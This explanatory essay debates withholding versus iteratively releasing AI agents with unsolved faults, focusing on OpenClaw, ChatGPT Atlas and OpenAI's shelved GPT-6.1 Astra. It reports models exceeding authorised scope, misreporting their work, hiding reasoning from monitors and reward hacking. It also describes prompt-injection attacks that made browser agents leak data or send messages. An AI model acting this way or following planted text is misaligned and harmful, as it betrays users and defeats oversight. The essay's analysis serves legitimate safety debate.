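# Unsolved reliability problems in AI products: withhold the product, or release it and develop fixes with the public

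## What the dispute is about

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its user's own computer. A chatbot only writes replies, but an agent acts for its user through tools such as a browser, email or a command line. The user sends a request through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and OpenClaw passes it to a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, then carries out the steps that the model's output calls for. OpenClaw's security programme lists steps that include running commands on the machine, reading and writing files, fetching web pages, scheduling tasks and sending messages. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the agent is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

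Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project. It is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. Two months later he announced its present name in a post on the project's site. By then it had over 100,000 stars (a mark of interest from users) on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, and had drawn two million visitors in one week. In the same post he reminded readers that prompt injection is "still an industry-wide unsolved problem". In prompt injection, an AI system reads text placed in its source material and follows it as if the user had written it. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI and, as Simon Willison (2026) noted, planned to hand the project to an independent foundation.

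Steinberger had given the public a powerful product with a serious fault that he knew about and nobody knew how to fix. The dispute is over whether he should have kept it back until someone found a fix, or whether releasing it helps people find one sooner. Large companies face the same choice. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). Some people favour withholding, which means keeping a finished or nearly finished product from outside users because of a known fault. Others favour iterative deployment, in which the developer releases successive systems to the public and uses what it learns to make the next one safer.

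### Open problems and patchable bugs

Most faults in software are bugs that a programmer can find and remove. For example, some bugs let a program write files outside the folder meant for them, which OpenClaw's developers addressed with a shared library of file operations that blocks such writes. They also study each security advisory (a formal notice of a vulnerability in a piece of software) to identify the type of mistake behind it, and write rules that detect the same mistake elsewhere. At one count they had 148 such rules, which an automatic check applies to proposed code changes. The project's security programme sets repair targets of seven days for critical vulnerabilities, 30 days for high-severity ones and 90 days for medium ones.

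An open problem is a known fault with no complete fix, so a seven-day target for prompt injection would make no sense. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the difference by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older website weakness in which text a visitor entered in a form could reach the database as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the visitor's text so that the database treats the text only as data, but language models have no equivalent. The Record, a cybersecurity news service, quoted the agency's view that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated. OpenClaw's maintainers also distinguish between the two kinds of fault. They do not accept a vulnerability report that shows only a prompt injection and no way past a permission rule, a login or a sandbox (a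 sealed-off area in which a program can do little damage).

A reliability problem can become less severe before it is solved. OpenClaw's documentation page *Prompt injection* describes a 2026 public contest that collected 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user, so these figures exclude harmful actions the user could have noticed. The same page cites success rates above 80% when human attackers adapt to state-of-the-art defences. The two results come from different tests, and either one alone would give a misleading picture of the problem.

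A developer can still repair particular cases when there is no general fix. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its faults) to discover working attacks on Atlas and patch them before criminals use them. Each patch deals with attacks that someone has found but leaves the weakness that made them possible.

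### Prompt injection and hallucination

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. At the foot of the page, the cook has written, as a joke, that any AI reading the recipe should add a rhyme about lentils. The agent's summary includes a rhyme, which the user never asked for. The agent had no reliable way to tell that the instruction came from the cook rather than the user.

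The cause lies in how a model takes in text. It receives the developer's standing rules, the user's request and the contents of the page as one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that there is no distinction inside a model between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'". Training can make a model more likely to follow its user than a web page. Developers can also label outside text, as OpenClaw does by wrapping documents and web pages in boundary markers before the model receives them. But the labels are part of the same sequence, so they make the model less likely to follow instructions in outside text without ruling it out.

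How much harm prompt injection can do depends on what the agent can access. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises developers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. Willison's "lethal trifecta", which Krebs on Security describes, is a quick test for the danger to private data. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An assistant that handles email has all three. Locking strangers out of the chat does not help much, since the agent still reads web pages, attachments and incoming mail for its owner.

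Removing one of the three features would protect the data, but it would also remove much of what people want an agent for. The Record mentions one proposed remedy whose author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Developers can already make a safe agent by making one that does very little, so when people call prompt injection unsolved, they mean that nobody has solved it for a broadly useful agent.

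Hallucination is a different kind of open problem. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A model asked when a village library opened may confidently answer "in 1931", although no record gives that year. The model produces a plausible continuation of the text, which can be false without anyone having planted an error. A reader may check the date before using it, but an agent may send it in a letter unchecked.

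Whether a reliability problem involves an attacker matters a good deal to the question of release. People run into hallucinations in ordinary use and have no reason to keep quiet about them. Attackers deliberately look for prompt injections, change their methods after each fix, and may keep what they find secret.

### Faults and dangerous capabilities

In both cases the user wants one thing and the product does another. This also happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox messages in bulk. According to Krebs on Security, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She did not mention an attacker in her account of the incident.

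Dangerous capability is a separate problem from unreliability, because the product does what its user wants and the user means harm. Krebs on Security also reports a case that Amazon's cloud division disclosed that month. A Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. More reliable services would only have helped him, so a developer worried about such users considers refusing requests, checking who the customers are, or withholding the capability.

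The dispute over unsolved reliability problems is mainly about faults, but faults can also let people misuse a product's capabilities in at least two ways. First, prompt injection can let someone other than the user take over an agent's capabilities. An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, began with a prompt injection and ended with unauthorised copies of OpenClaw installed on thousands of machines with full system access. Second, the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are unreliable, so a user can sometimes talk the model into providing a capability that the safeguards were meant to block. An argument that would justify releasing a product that merely makes mistakes may not be enough in these cases.

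### Five things called openness

People on both sides argue about whether AI development should be "open", and they use the word for at least five different arrangements. A developer can adopt almost any one of them without the others.

| What is open | What outsiders can do | Example without the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Use the product | A company sells an agent and keeps its code, its model and its test results secret |
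| Open source code | Read, change and share the program | A hobbyist publishes the code of an unfinished agent that depends on a company's closed model |
| Open weights | Run and retrain the model, using the numbers it learned in training | A laboratory publishes a model's weights but not its training code or its test results |
| Outside testing | Look for faults with the developer's permission | Hired experts examine an unreleased product under a secrecy agreement |
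| Published findings | Learn which faults the developer knows about | A laboratory describes a fault in a system that it never releases |

OpenAI has released Atlas to the public and published some findings, but it has not released the model's weights. Even without the weights, users posted demonstrations of successful prompt injections soon after the launch, and within hours Brave, which makes a rival browser, published an account of attacks that work against AI browsers.

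OpenClaw's code is open, but the model it uses may not be. Users can connect it to Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, or to an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5. Volunteers can improve everything around the model, such as permissions, sandboxes and file handling. But the confusion between data and instructions arises inside the model, and only the developer of a closed model can retrain it. OpenClaw also invites anyone to contribute to its threat model (a catalogue of the ways an attacker might do damage), but its plan for a full code review has the developers fix all critical and high-severity findings before disclosing them.

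### The range of release choices

Withholding and release are not the only two options. A developer with an open problem on its hands can choose among at least five courses, here in order of how many people they expose to the fault:

- Do not build the product. Nobody gains from it or suffers from it, and the developer learns about the fault only from research and from other people's products.
- Keep it for internal use, which means the developer's own use of a system that it has not released. The developer's staff meet the fault in real work, though an agent with internet access can still affect people outside the company.
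- Make a limited release, with access for chosen users or with reduced functions, and widen it as evidence comes in.
- Release it to the public with warnings. The developer tells users about the fault and leaves the decision to them.
- Release it as open source. Anyone can inspect and repair the program, and anyone can also remove its protections.

Products often fall between withholding and full release. OpenAI released Atlas to the public but labelled its agent mode experimental. It also added a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user alert on sensitive sites. Willison was unimpressed, writing that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times.

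The courses also differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. A company that runs a product on its own servers can change it for everyone overnight or switch it off. Steinberger could stop work on OpenClaw, but he could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded, and users who ignored his updates would keep the old faults. A mistaken open-source release may therefore do more harm than a mistaken limited one, even if both start with the same number of users.

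### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether outsiders produce fixes. They clearly help with bugs. Steinberger thanked security researchers for hardening OpenClaw in a release with 34 security-related changes. It is less clear whether they help with deeper problems. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the developers can repair vulnerabilities but cannot easily solve the underlying issue of an agent that acts on its own. He still thought it was good that hobbyists were trying OpenClaw before businesses did, because their experience could teach researchers how such systems fail.

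The two sides also disagree about how much is lost by waiting. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If that is right, waiting for a complete fix would probably mean never releasing the product, so those who favour withholding it have to say what lesser degree of safety would be enough. Those who favour release have to say what users would lose while the product is withheld, and whether avoiding that loss justifies the risk.

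Competition also creates release pressure, the push to launch earlier because a developer that delays loses users, revenue or position to a rival. Atlas, for example, entered a market where Perplexity already offered an AI browser and Google and Microsoft were also competing. Release pressure may make one developer's restraint pointless if the public simply gets a similar product from someone else, but it may also serve as an excuse for launching early.

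The last disagreement is about who bears the harm. A programmer who installs OpenClaw on a spare computer knowingly takes a risk. George Chalhoub of University College London doubted that most users of AI browsers do the same, since many import their passwords and browsing history without realising what they share. People whose emails are in a user's inbox can also be harmed, and they have not agreed to the risk.

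## The case for withholding a product until the problem is solved

The argument for withholding gives most weight to people who never agreed to the risk, and to users who cannot tell how much risk they are taking. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer knows about the fault before release.
2. No patch removes it.
3. Attackers choose when to exploit it.
4. The harm grows with the number of users.
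5. A warning does not protect people who cannot judge the risk.
6. So the developer should wait until someone has solved the problem.

The five premises are empirical, so evidence could show that any of them is false of a particular product. The conclusion also depends on a moral principle, roughly that a developer may not impose a serious known risk on people who cannot judge or avoid it, even if most of them would gain. Someone who thinks large benefits to many users can justify some harm to a few could accept all five premises and still favour release.

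### How well the premises hold

Developers' knowledge of these problems is rarely disputed. OpenAI and Steinberger both described prompt injection as unsolved while offering products vulnerable to it. This matters because a developer that releases a product with a known fault has decided that other people will bear the risk, whereas one that missed the fault may only have been careless.

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay quoted by Willison (2025), security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan explain why patches for prompt injection fail. Developers can put boundary markers around a web page, but an attacker can write the same markers into the page. If developers train a model to rank some instructions above others, the attacker's text can claim the higher rank. Adding a separate model gives the attacker another model to attack. The problem can also outlast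 a single task, because an agent that summarises its past work may copy a malicious instruction into the summary. Wiping the agent's memory also wipes information that the user needs. Schneier and Raghavan write that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" (large language models), which leaves open that someone will build a different kind of model without the weakness.

Test results can make a product look safer than it is because attackers choose their moment and method. A test averages over many attacks, most of which may fail, but an attacker can try hundreds in private and use only the one that works. Brave's security team showed that a working attack can be simple. They hid text in an image, too faint for a person to see, and gave a screenshot of it to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet followed the text's instructions to find the user's email address and send it to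 an outside website. When asked to visit a certain page, Fellou, another AI browser, opened Gmail and leaked private data, following text on the page that included an order never to ask the user for confirmation. These were demonstrations by a rival browser company, so they show that the attacks work but not how often criminals use them.

Hallucination involves no attacker, so the argument is weaker for a product whose only open problem is hallucination.

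An attack can affect more people when a product has more users. Suppose a malicious web page works on one agent in 200, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 contest. It would work on about five agents if a thousand read the page, and on about 5,000 if a million did. The true figure could be far higher, because an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others. Supporters of release argue that more users also means more people to notice and report faults.

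OpenAI warned users on its Atlas help page to be cautious and to monitor the agent. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that the company also recommended specific instructions, since broad ones make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. This advice is sensible, but users cannot watch for text they cannot see, and constant supervision removes much of the reason for having an agent. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan it was reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users. This is an expert's judgement, and testing the premise properly would require comparing how users behave with and without a warning.

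### "Do not sell it" and "do not use it yet"

Critics of AI agents often argue for less than withholding them. When OpenAI launched Atlas, Willison wrote that the risks of browser agents felt "insurmountably high" to him, and that he would not trust any of them until security researchers had given them "a very thorough beating". He was deciding what he would use himself, and did not call on OpenAI to withdraw the product. His condition requires some kind of release, because researchers need access to a product to attack it, though they could get that access under a private agreement before the public launch. He had also asked for a detailed explanation of Atlas's defences, and he later noted that Stuckey had published one the next day.

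In October 2025, Willison thought he would lose little by waiting. Agent mode reminded him of a first-time computer user learning to use a mouse, and he hadn't found a task he wanted it for. A year later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was offering a model for work such as building financial models and scientific projects, so people probably give up more by going without an agent now than they did then.

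Schneier and Raghavan argue that security requires boundaries and that language models dissolve them. One could conclude from this diagnosis that nobody should sell agents, or that developers should put the boundaries outside the model. The NCSC's December 2025 post also supports the premise that no patch removes the fault. But the agency was advising developers on how to build with language models, which would have little purpose if it wanted them to withhold all such products.

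Gartner, a technology advisory firm, went further in the same month and recommended that companies block AI browsers for now. Even this advice is directed at customers. An employer that follows it protects all its staff, including those who don't understand prompt injection, but nobody makes that decision for people using a browser at home.

Advice not to use a product yet protects only people who hear it and can act on it. It doesn't help someone whose messages are in a careless user's inbox. If warnings fail the people most at risk, advice like Willison's or Gartner's will fail many of them too, and the developer is in the best position to protect them.

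### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Rai reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking with the user, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI found more of what it called deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

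Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting in a shared calendar, but the calendar's settings block the change. An agent that oversteps its authority might log in through a colleague's account and move the meeting anyway, while one that misreports its work might tell the user it had moved the meeting when it had not.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the tests also found that the model was better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still let it push through obstacles. The two aims conflict because a missing permission is an obstacle, and a persistent agent may find a way round it. A developer could make the agent stop at every difficulty, but then it would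 finish very little.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user. Meeting a bar is a different standard from solving the problem. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how that model behaved in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after finding it worse in important ways than a model the public could already use.

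On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI said that incident involved a different model from the one this decision concerns, according to Mint.

Independent researchers mostly approved. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects their comments of 29 September. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the cause in place, so evidence of a fix has to come from elsewhere. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step. He thought slowing development was beside the point and that governments should set enforceable limits.

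Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, gave the most direct defence of withholding. He found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a vehicle whose brakes it knows sometimes fail. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because carmakers know how to build brakes that hardly ever fail, so a regulator can tell a company with bad brakes to fit good ones. Nobody yet knows how to build a broadly useful agent that always stays within its authority.

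Baronchelli's other argument, which may be stronger, is that a fault that looks small in testing could become serious when many agents work together. His research suggests that tests of a single agent cannot always predict how a group will behave. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. He wanted to slow deployment while research continued.

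OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra but kept its base model (the model before later training) for future versions of GPT-6. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Jain said the company would look for the root cause and use further training to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as a model for users' hardest projects and Sol as a more efficient model for everyday work.

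It is less clear whether those seven weeks fixed the faults. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the new models. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as people intend, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI therefore released a model that still had a version of the reporting fault that had led it to withhold the previous one. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not measure how much the new model improved on the withheld one. Thezvi took the similar scores as a sign that alignment had worsened, on the view that tests become more misleading over time.

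An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, was more favourable. It measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the test without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Reward hacking resembles the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model that rarely cheats on tests might still exceed its authority in a user's account.

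### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios a week after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The debates also covered whether to reserve future frontier models, the most capable ones, for internal use. Business Today's account of the story adds the option of giving outsiders limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

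Part of the worry is about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. As models become more capable, they find more ways to earn the reward without doing what the developer intended, including ways around safety limits. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, waiting may not be enough, because a developer that cannot trust its monitoring may not know when it has solved the problem.

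These sources are unnamed, and the public cannot check the models from outside. The two dozen people Mills spoke to include some from outside the companies, so the figure does not show how many employees hold the view. Worried staff may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. The article's headline on Axios called the models "too powerful to ever release", although the text includes insiders who expect a fix. Still, OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading some monitoring makes the sources' account more believable.

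Employees with direct knowledge of the issue told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This last point is both a defence of the company and an objection to withholding.

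### If nobody ever solves the problem

OpenAI doubted that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection and compared it to scams and social engineering, in which criminals trick people into giving up money or secrets. Email has carried fraud for decades, yet few people think its developers should have withheld it until fraud ended. If prompt injection is similar, waiting for a solution means never releasing the product, and the same argument would rule out products that most people are glad to have. Supporters of withholding have several possible replies, but each requires a concession.

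Advocates of withholding could accept that some products should never be released. Eriksen told Nolan that prompt injection is arguably "a feature, not a bug". An agent is useful partly because what it reads can change what it does, and attackers exploit the same property. On this view, perhaps nobody should sell an agent that can both read the open web and access a bank account. Anyone who takes this position can't call withholding a delay and has to admit that users would lose the benefits permanently.

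A threshold of acceptable risk, under which the developer would release the product once the fault fell below a stated level, is easier to defend. In Gray Swan's tests of resistance to prompt injection, UA.News reports, the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A limit of 5% would therefore allow the release of Gemini but not Nemotron. But a success rate of 2.3% could still produce many victims if attacks are common. Supporters of a threshold therefore concede that the product will harm some people, and their dispute with those who favour release is then about how much harm is acceptable.

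A threshold also needs trustworthy measurements. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers rely on limited tests because nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so its test results can be better or worse than its behaviour in real use. In one OpenAI study, models that often engaged in "metagaming" (reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even when they gave the wrong rate, but a threshold depends on the rate itself. Requiring each model to be no worse than the last may be easier, but that rule would let a developer keep releasing products with the same fault.

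Developers could instead redesign the product to remove at least one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta". Atlas is a partial example. Its agent cannot run code in the browser, download files or use saved passwords, according to the help page Willison quotes. Ordinary software can enforce these limits whatever the model reads. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to ask before many important actions, but this protection is weaker because it depends on the model, and hidden text can target it, as it did in the Fellou attack. The redesign makes the product less useful. In Atlas's logged-out mode, for example, the agent can look up recipes but cannot answer its user's email.

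Developers could also wait for a new kind of model that reliably separates instructions from data. This would keep the demand that the problem be solved before release, and would give "solved" a definite meaning for prompt injection. It might not prevent the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, which could overstep its authority without any attacker. A developer that waits must also pay for the research without knowing when, or whether, it will have a product to sell.

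## The case for releasing the product and fixing it in public

People who favour release usually accept that the product has a serious fault, but they disagree with those who would wait about how people will learn to fix it. They expect faster progress once others use, attack and repair the product than from a developer working alone. Steinberger and OpenAI have both made similar arguments. But copies of OpenClaw run on their users' machines while OpenAI's models run on servers it controls, so the argument does not support both releases equally well.

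### Steinberger's reasons

Steinberger doubts that a cautious company would have made OpenClaw. In an AFP interview published in Dawn's *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming* (2026), he said the big AI companies "would have worried too much about what could go wrong". If he is right, caution keeps some useful products from being built, and nobody sees what was lost. He also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenClaw had shown there was a need for such an agent, so more people would now research prompt injection, "and eventually we'll figure it out".

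According to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* (2026), OpenClaw's popularity led many researchers to investigate it. They found vulnerabilities, badly configured copies and malicious skills (add-ons that teach the agent new tasks). They also found that it was susceptible to prompt injection, which Steinberger already knew.

Another of his reasons is that people learn about AI by using it. He told Fridman that many older people have not used AI enough to sense when it is good and when they need to think critically about its output. This is plausible for hallucinations, since someone who catches a chatbot inventing a date will probably check the next one. It is less plausible for prompt injection, because a successful attack may leave no visible sign. A user could run an agent for months, suffer several attacks and conclude that it was safe.

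Steinberger did not want everyone to learn this way. He told AFP that he had deliberately not simplified installation, so that people would stop and read about AI's mistakes and prompt injection first. When newcomers asked him what a terminal was (the window in which a programmer types commands), he told them they shouldn't use OpenClaw yet, but they installed it anyway. Other companies began selling easier ways to install it, which worried him, and experts were helping people set up their agents at the Tokyo gathering where he spoke to AFP, so people no longer had to manage the difficult installation themselves.

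His last reason is that newer models are harder to fool. He put his own bot in a public chat room and kept the file that defines its personality private. He told Fridman that people tried to extract the file by prompt injection and that the bot laughed at them. He said attacks were still possible but took much more work than a few years earlier. He also warned users against cheap models and weak models that run on their own computers, which he called "very gullible".

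Two informal tests fit this pattern. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, with a few lines of instructions against prompt injection. It received more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people and never leaked the secret. In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a reporter connected OpenClaw to a small model on his own machine, had it summarise the emails in a throwaway account, and easily hijacked it.

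Irarrázaval's result is encouraging, but the test was easier on the agent than a real attack might be. He had told it not to reply, to save money, so most attackers got no feedback they could use to improve their attempts. After about 500 emails, the agent noted in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. Even if all 6,000 emails had been independent attempts of equal quality, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 2,000. Irarrázaval became more optimistic but still would not trust an agent with unlimited permissions.

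Better resistance to attacks doesn't necessarily reduce harm. Fridman suggested, and Steinberger agreed, that as models improve, attacks may succeed less often but do more damage, because people give a more capable agent more to do. If a new model halves the success rate of attacks, but its users respond by giving it access to accounts worth three times as much, the expected loss per attack rises by half.

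### The hammer comparison

AFP asked Steinberger whether he worried that people would use OpenClaw for illicit purposes. He said he worried a bit, but pointed out that a person can get hurt with a hammer. "So should we not build hammers anymore?" he asked.

The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a product must be harmless before release, since few useful tools would pass that test. But an agent, unlike a hammer, can follow a stranger's instructions and act against its owner. In OpenAI's demonstration on Atlas, an attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation. The user had no obvious reason to expect danger from such an ordinary request.

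Steinberger told Fridman that the risk is much smaller if the owner is the only person who talks to the agent and keeps it on a private network. In OpenAI's example, though, the attacker only needed to send an email.

The hammer comparison also makes Steinberger sound less cautious than he is, because nobody tells beginners to read about hammers and wait a few months before using one. When he joined OpenAI, Steinberger wrote that he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", and that this would take much more thought about safety, as well as access to the latest models and research. OpenClaw's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, called it "both a product and an experiment" and said he would not give it unrestricted access to his own business, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. They seem to think informed volunteers should have the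 agent now and everyone else should have a safer one later, but publishing the code made the current agent available to both groups at once.

### OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment

OpenAI makes a more general argument for release. In a submission to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) repeated its earlier view that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because testing cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. The company also argues that society needs time to adapt, and that people adapt better to a series of gradually improving systems than to a very powerful one that arrives without warning.

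The rest of the case for release depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two possibilities. If progress is discontinuous, weak systems suddenly give way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do people's intellectual work as well as they can. Developers should then treat present systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as practice for AGI. If progress is continuous, AGI is one point in a long series, and developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now believes progress is continuous, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

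OpenAI also had commercial reasons for release. It acknowledged in the 2024 submission that selling access to its models helps pay for its research and safety work. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI needs to see the technology in the real world and get feedback to develop it further. The commercial motive doesn't refute this argument, since a company can learn from its customers while profiting from them, but it does give OpenAI a reason to overestimate how much it will learn.

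In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. When a new version differs in only one respect, the developer has a good idea of what caused any new fault, and most of what it learned from the old version still applies. Trager was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be so similar. The company itself accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

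A product can also change a lot when its model changes only a little. On 29 September 2026, the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI introduced always-on agents called Dots. *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (CityNews, 2026) describes them as proactively completing ongoing tasks for their users. Atlas's Watch Mode paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. Experience with that safeguard would be of limited help for an agent meant to work while the user does something else.

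The doctrine does not commit OpenAI to releasing everything. The company expects that some future models may be too risky to release widely, and that it might restrict them to trusted users or release only tools the models have developed. After the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, chief executive Sam Altman told CNBC that requirements rise as models become more powerful, according to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*. He said the model was only a little worse on some safety tests and described the decision as extra caution.

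Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, also supports releasing systems in steps. He objected that, under the company's statement, anyone who wanted to delay seemed to need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger; "otherwise, just keep shipping". A developer could believe that it learns from each release and still require itself to show beforehand that the release is safe enough.

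### What happened with Atlas

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, complained that Altman never explained how repeated release was meant to fix anything. In The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, he called "gradual iterative deployment" "utterly empty as a safety measure". He imagined a drug company announcing that it would deal with a drug's known dangers by gradually giving it to more people. Drug companies have to test on people who have agreed to the risk, and must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it widely.

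Medicine also learns from wide use, since researchers continue to study a drug after its approval, as Mizrahi notes. OpenAI has an advantage over a drug company because it can update a product for every user at once. But drugs do not face attackers who adapt to each improvement, so a good result in an early drug trial is more likely to last. Mizrahi wrote in 2023, before OpenAI had a browser agent. Atlas later gave the company a chance to show how fixing a released product would work.

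OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* announced the browser for macOS on 21 October 2025. The browser was open to free users, but its agent was available only to paying customers, as a preview. OpenAI had spent thousands of hours attacking its agent technology, and it warned that "our safeguards will not stop every attack". Stuckey, the security chief who called prompt injection unsolved at the launch, said the company had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added systems to detect and block attacks, and prepared to respond quickly to new ones.

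Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent, according to Fortune (2025). In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) describes trying Watch Mode on GitHub and a banking site the day after launch. It did not activate on either site, and Atlas carried on when he switched to another application. Willison did like the plan for rapid response. OpenAI could watch its whole user base for signs of a new attack, so a successful attack should not work for long. This is one answer to Mizrahi, although it would not protect the first victims of an attack.

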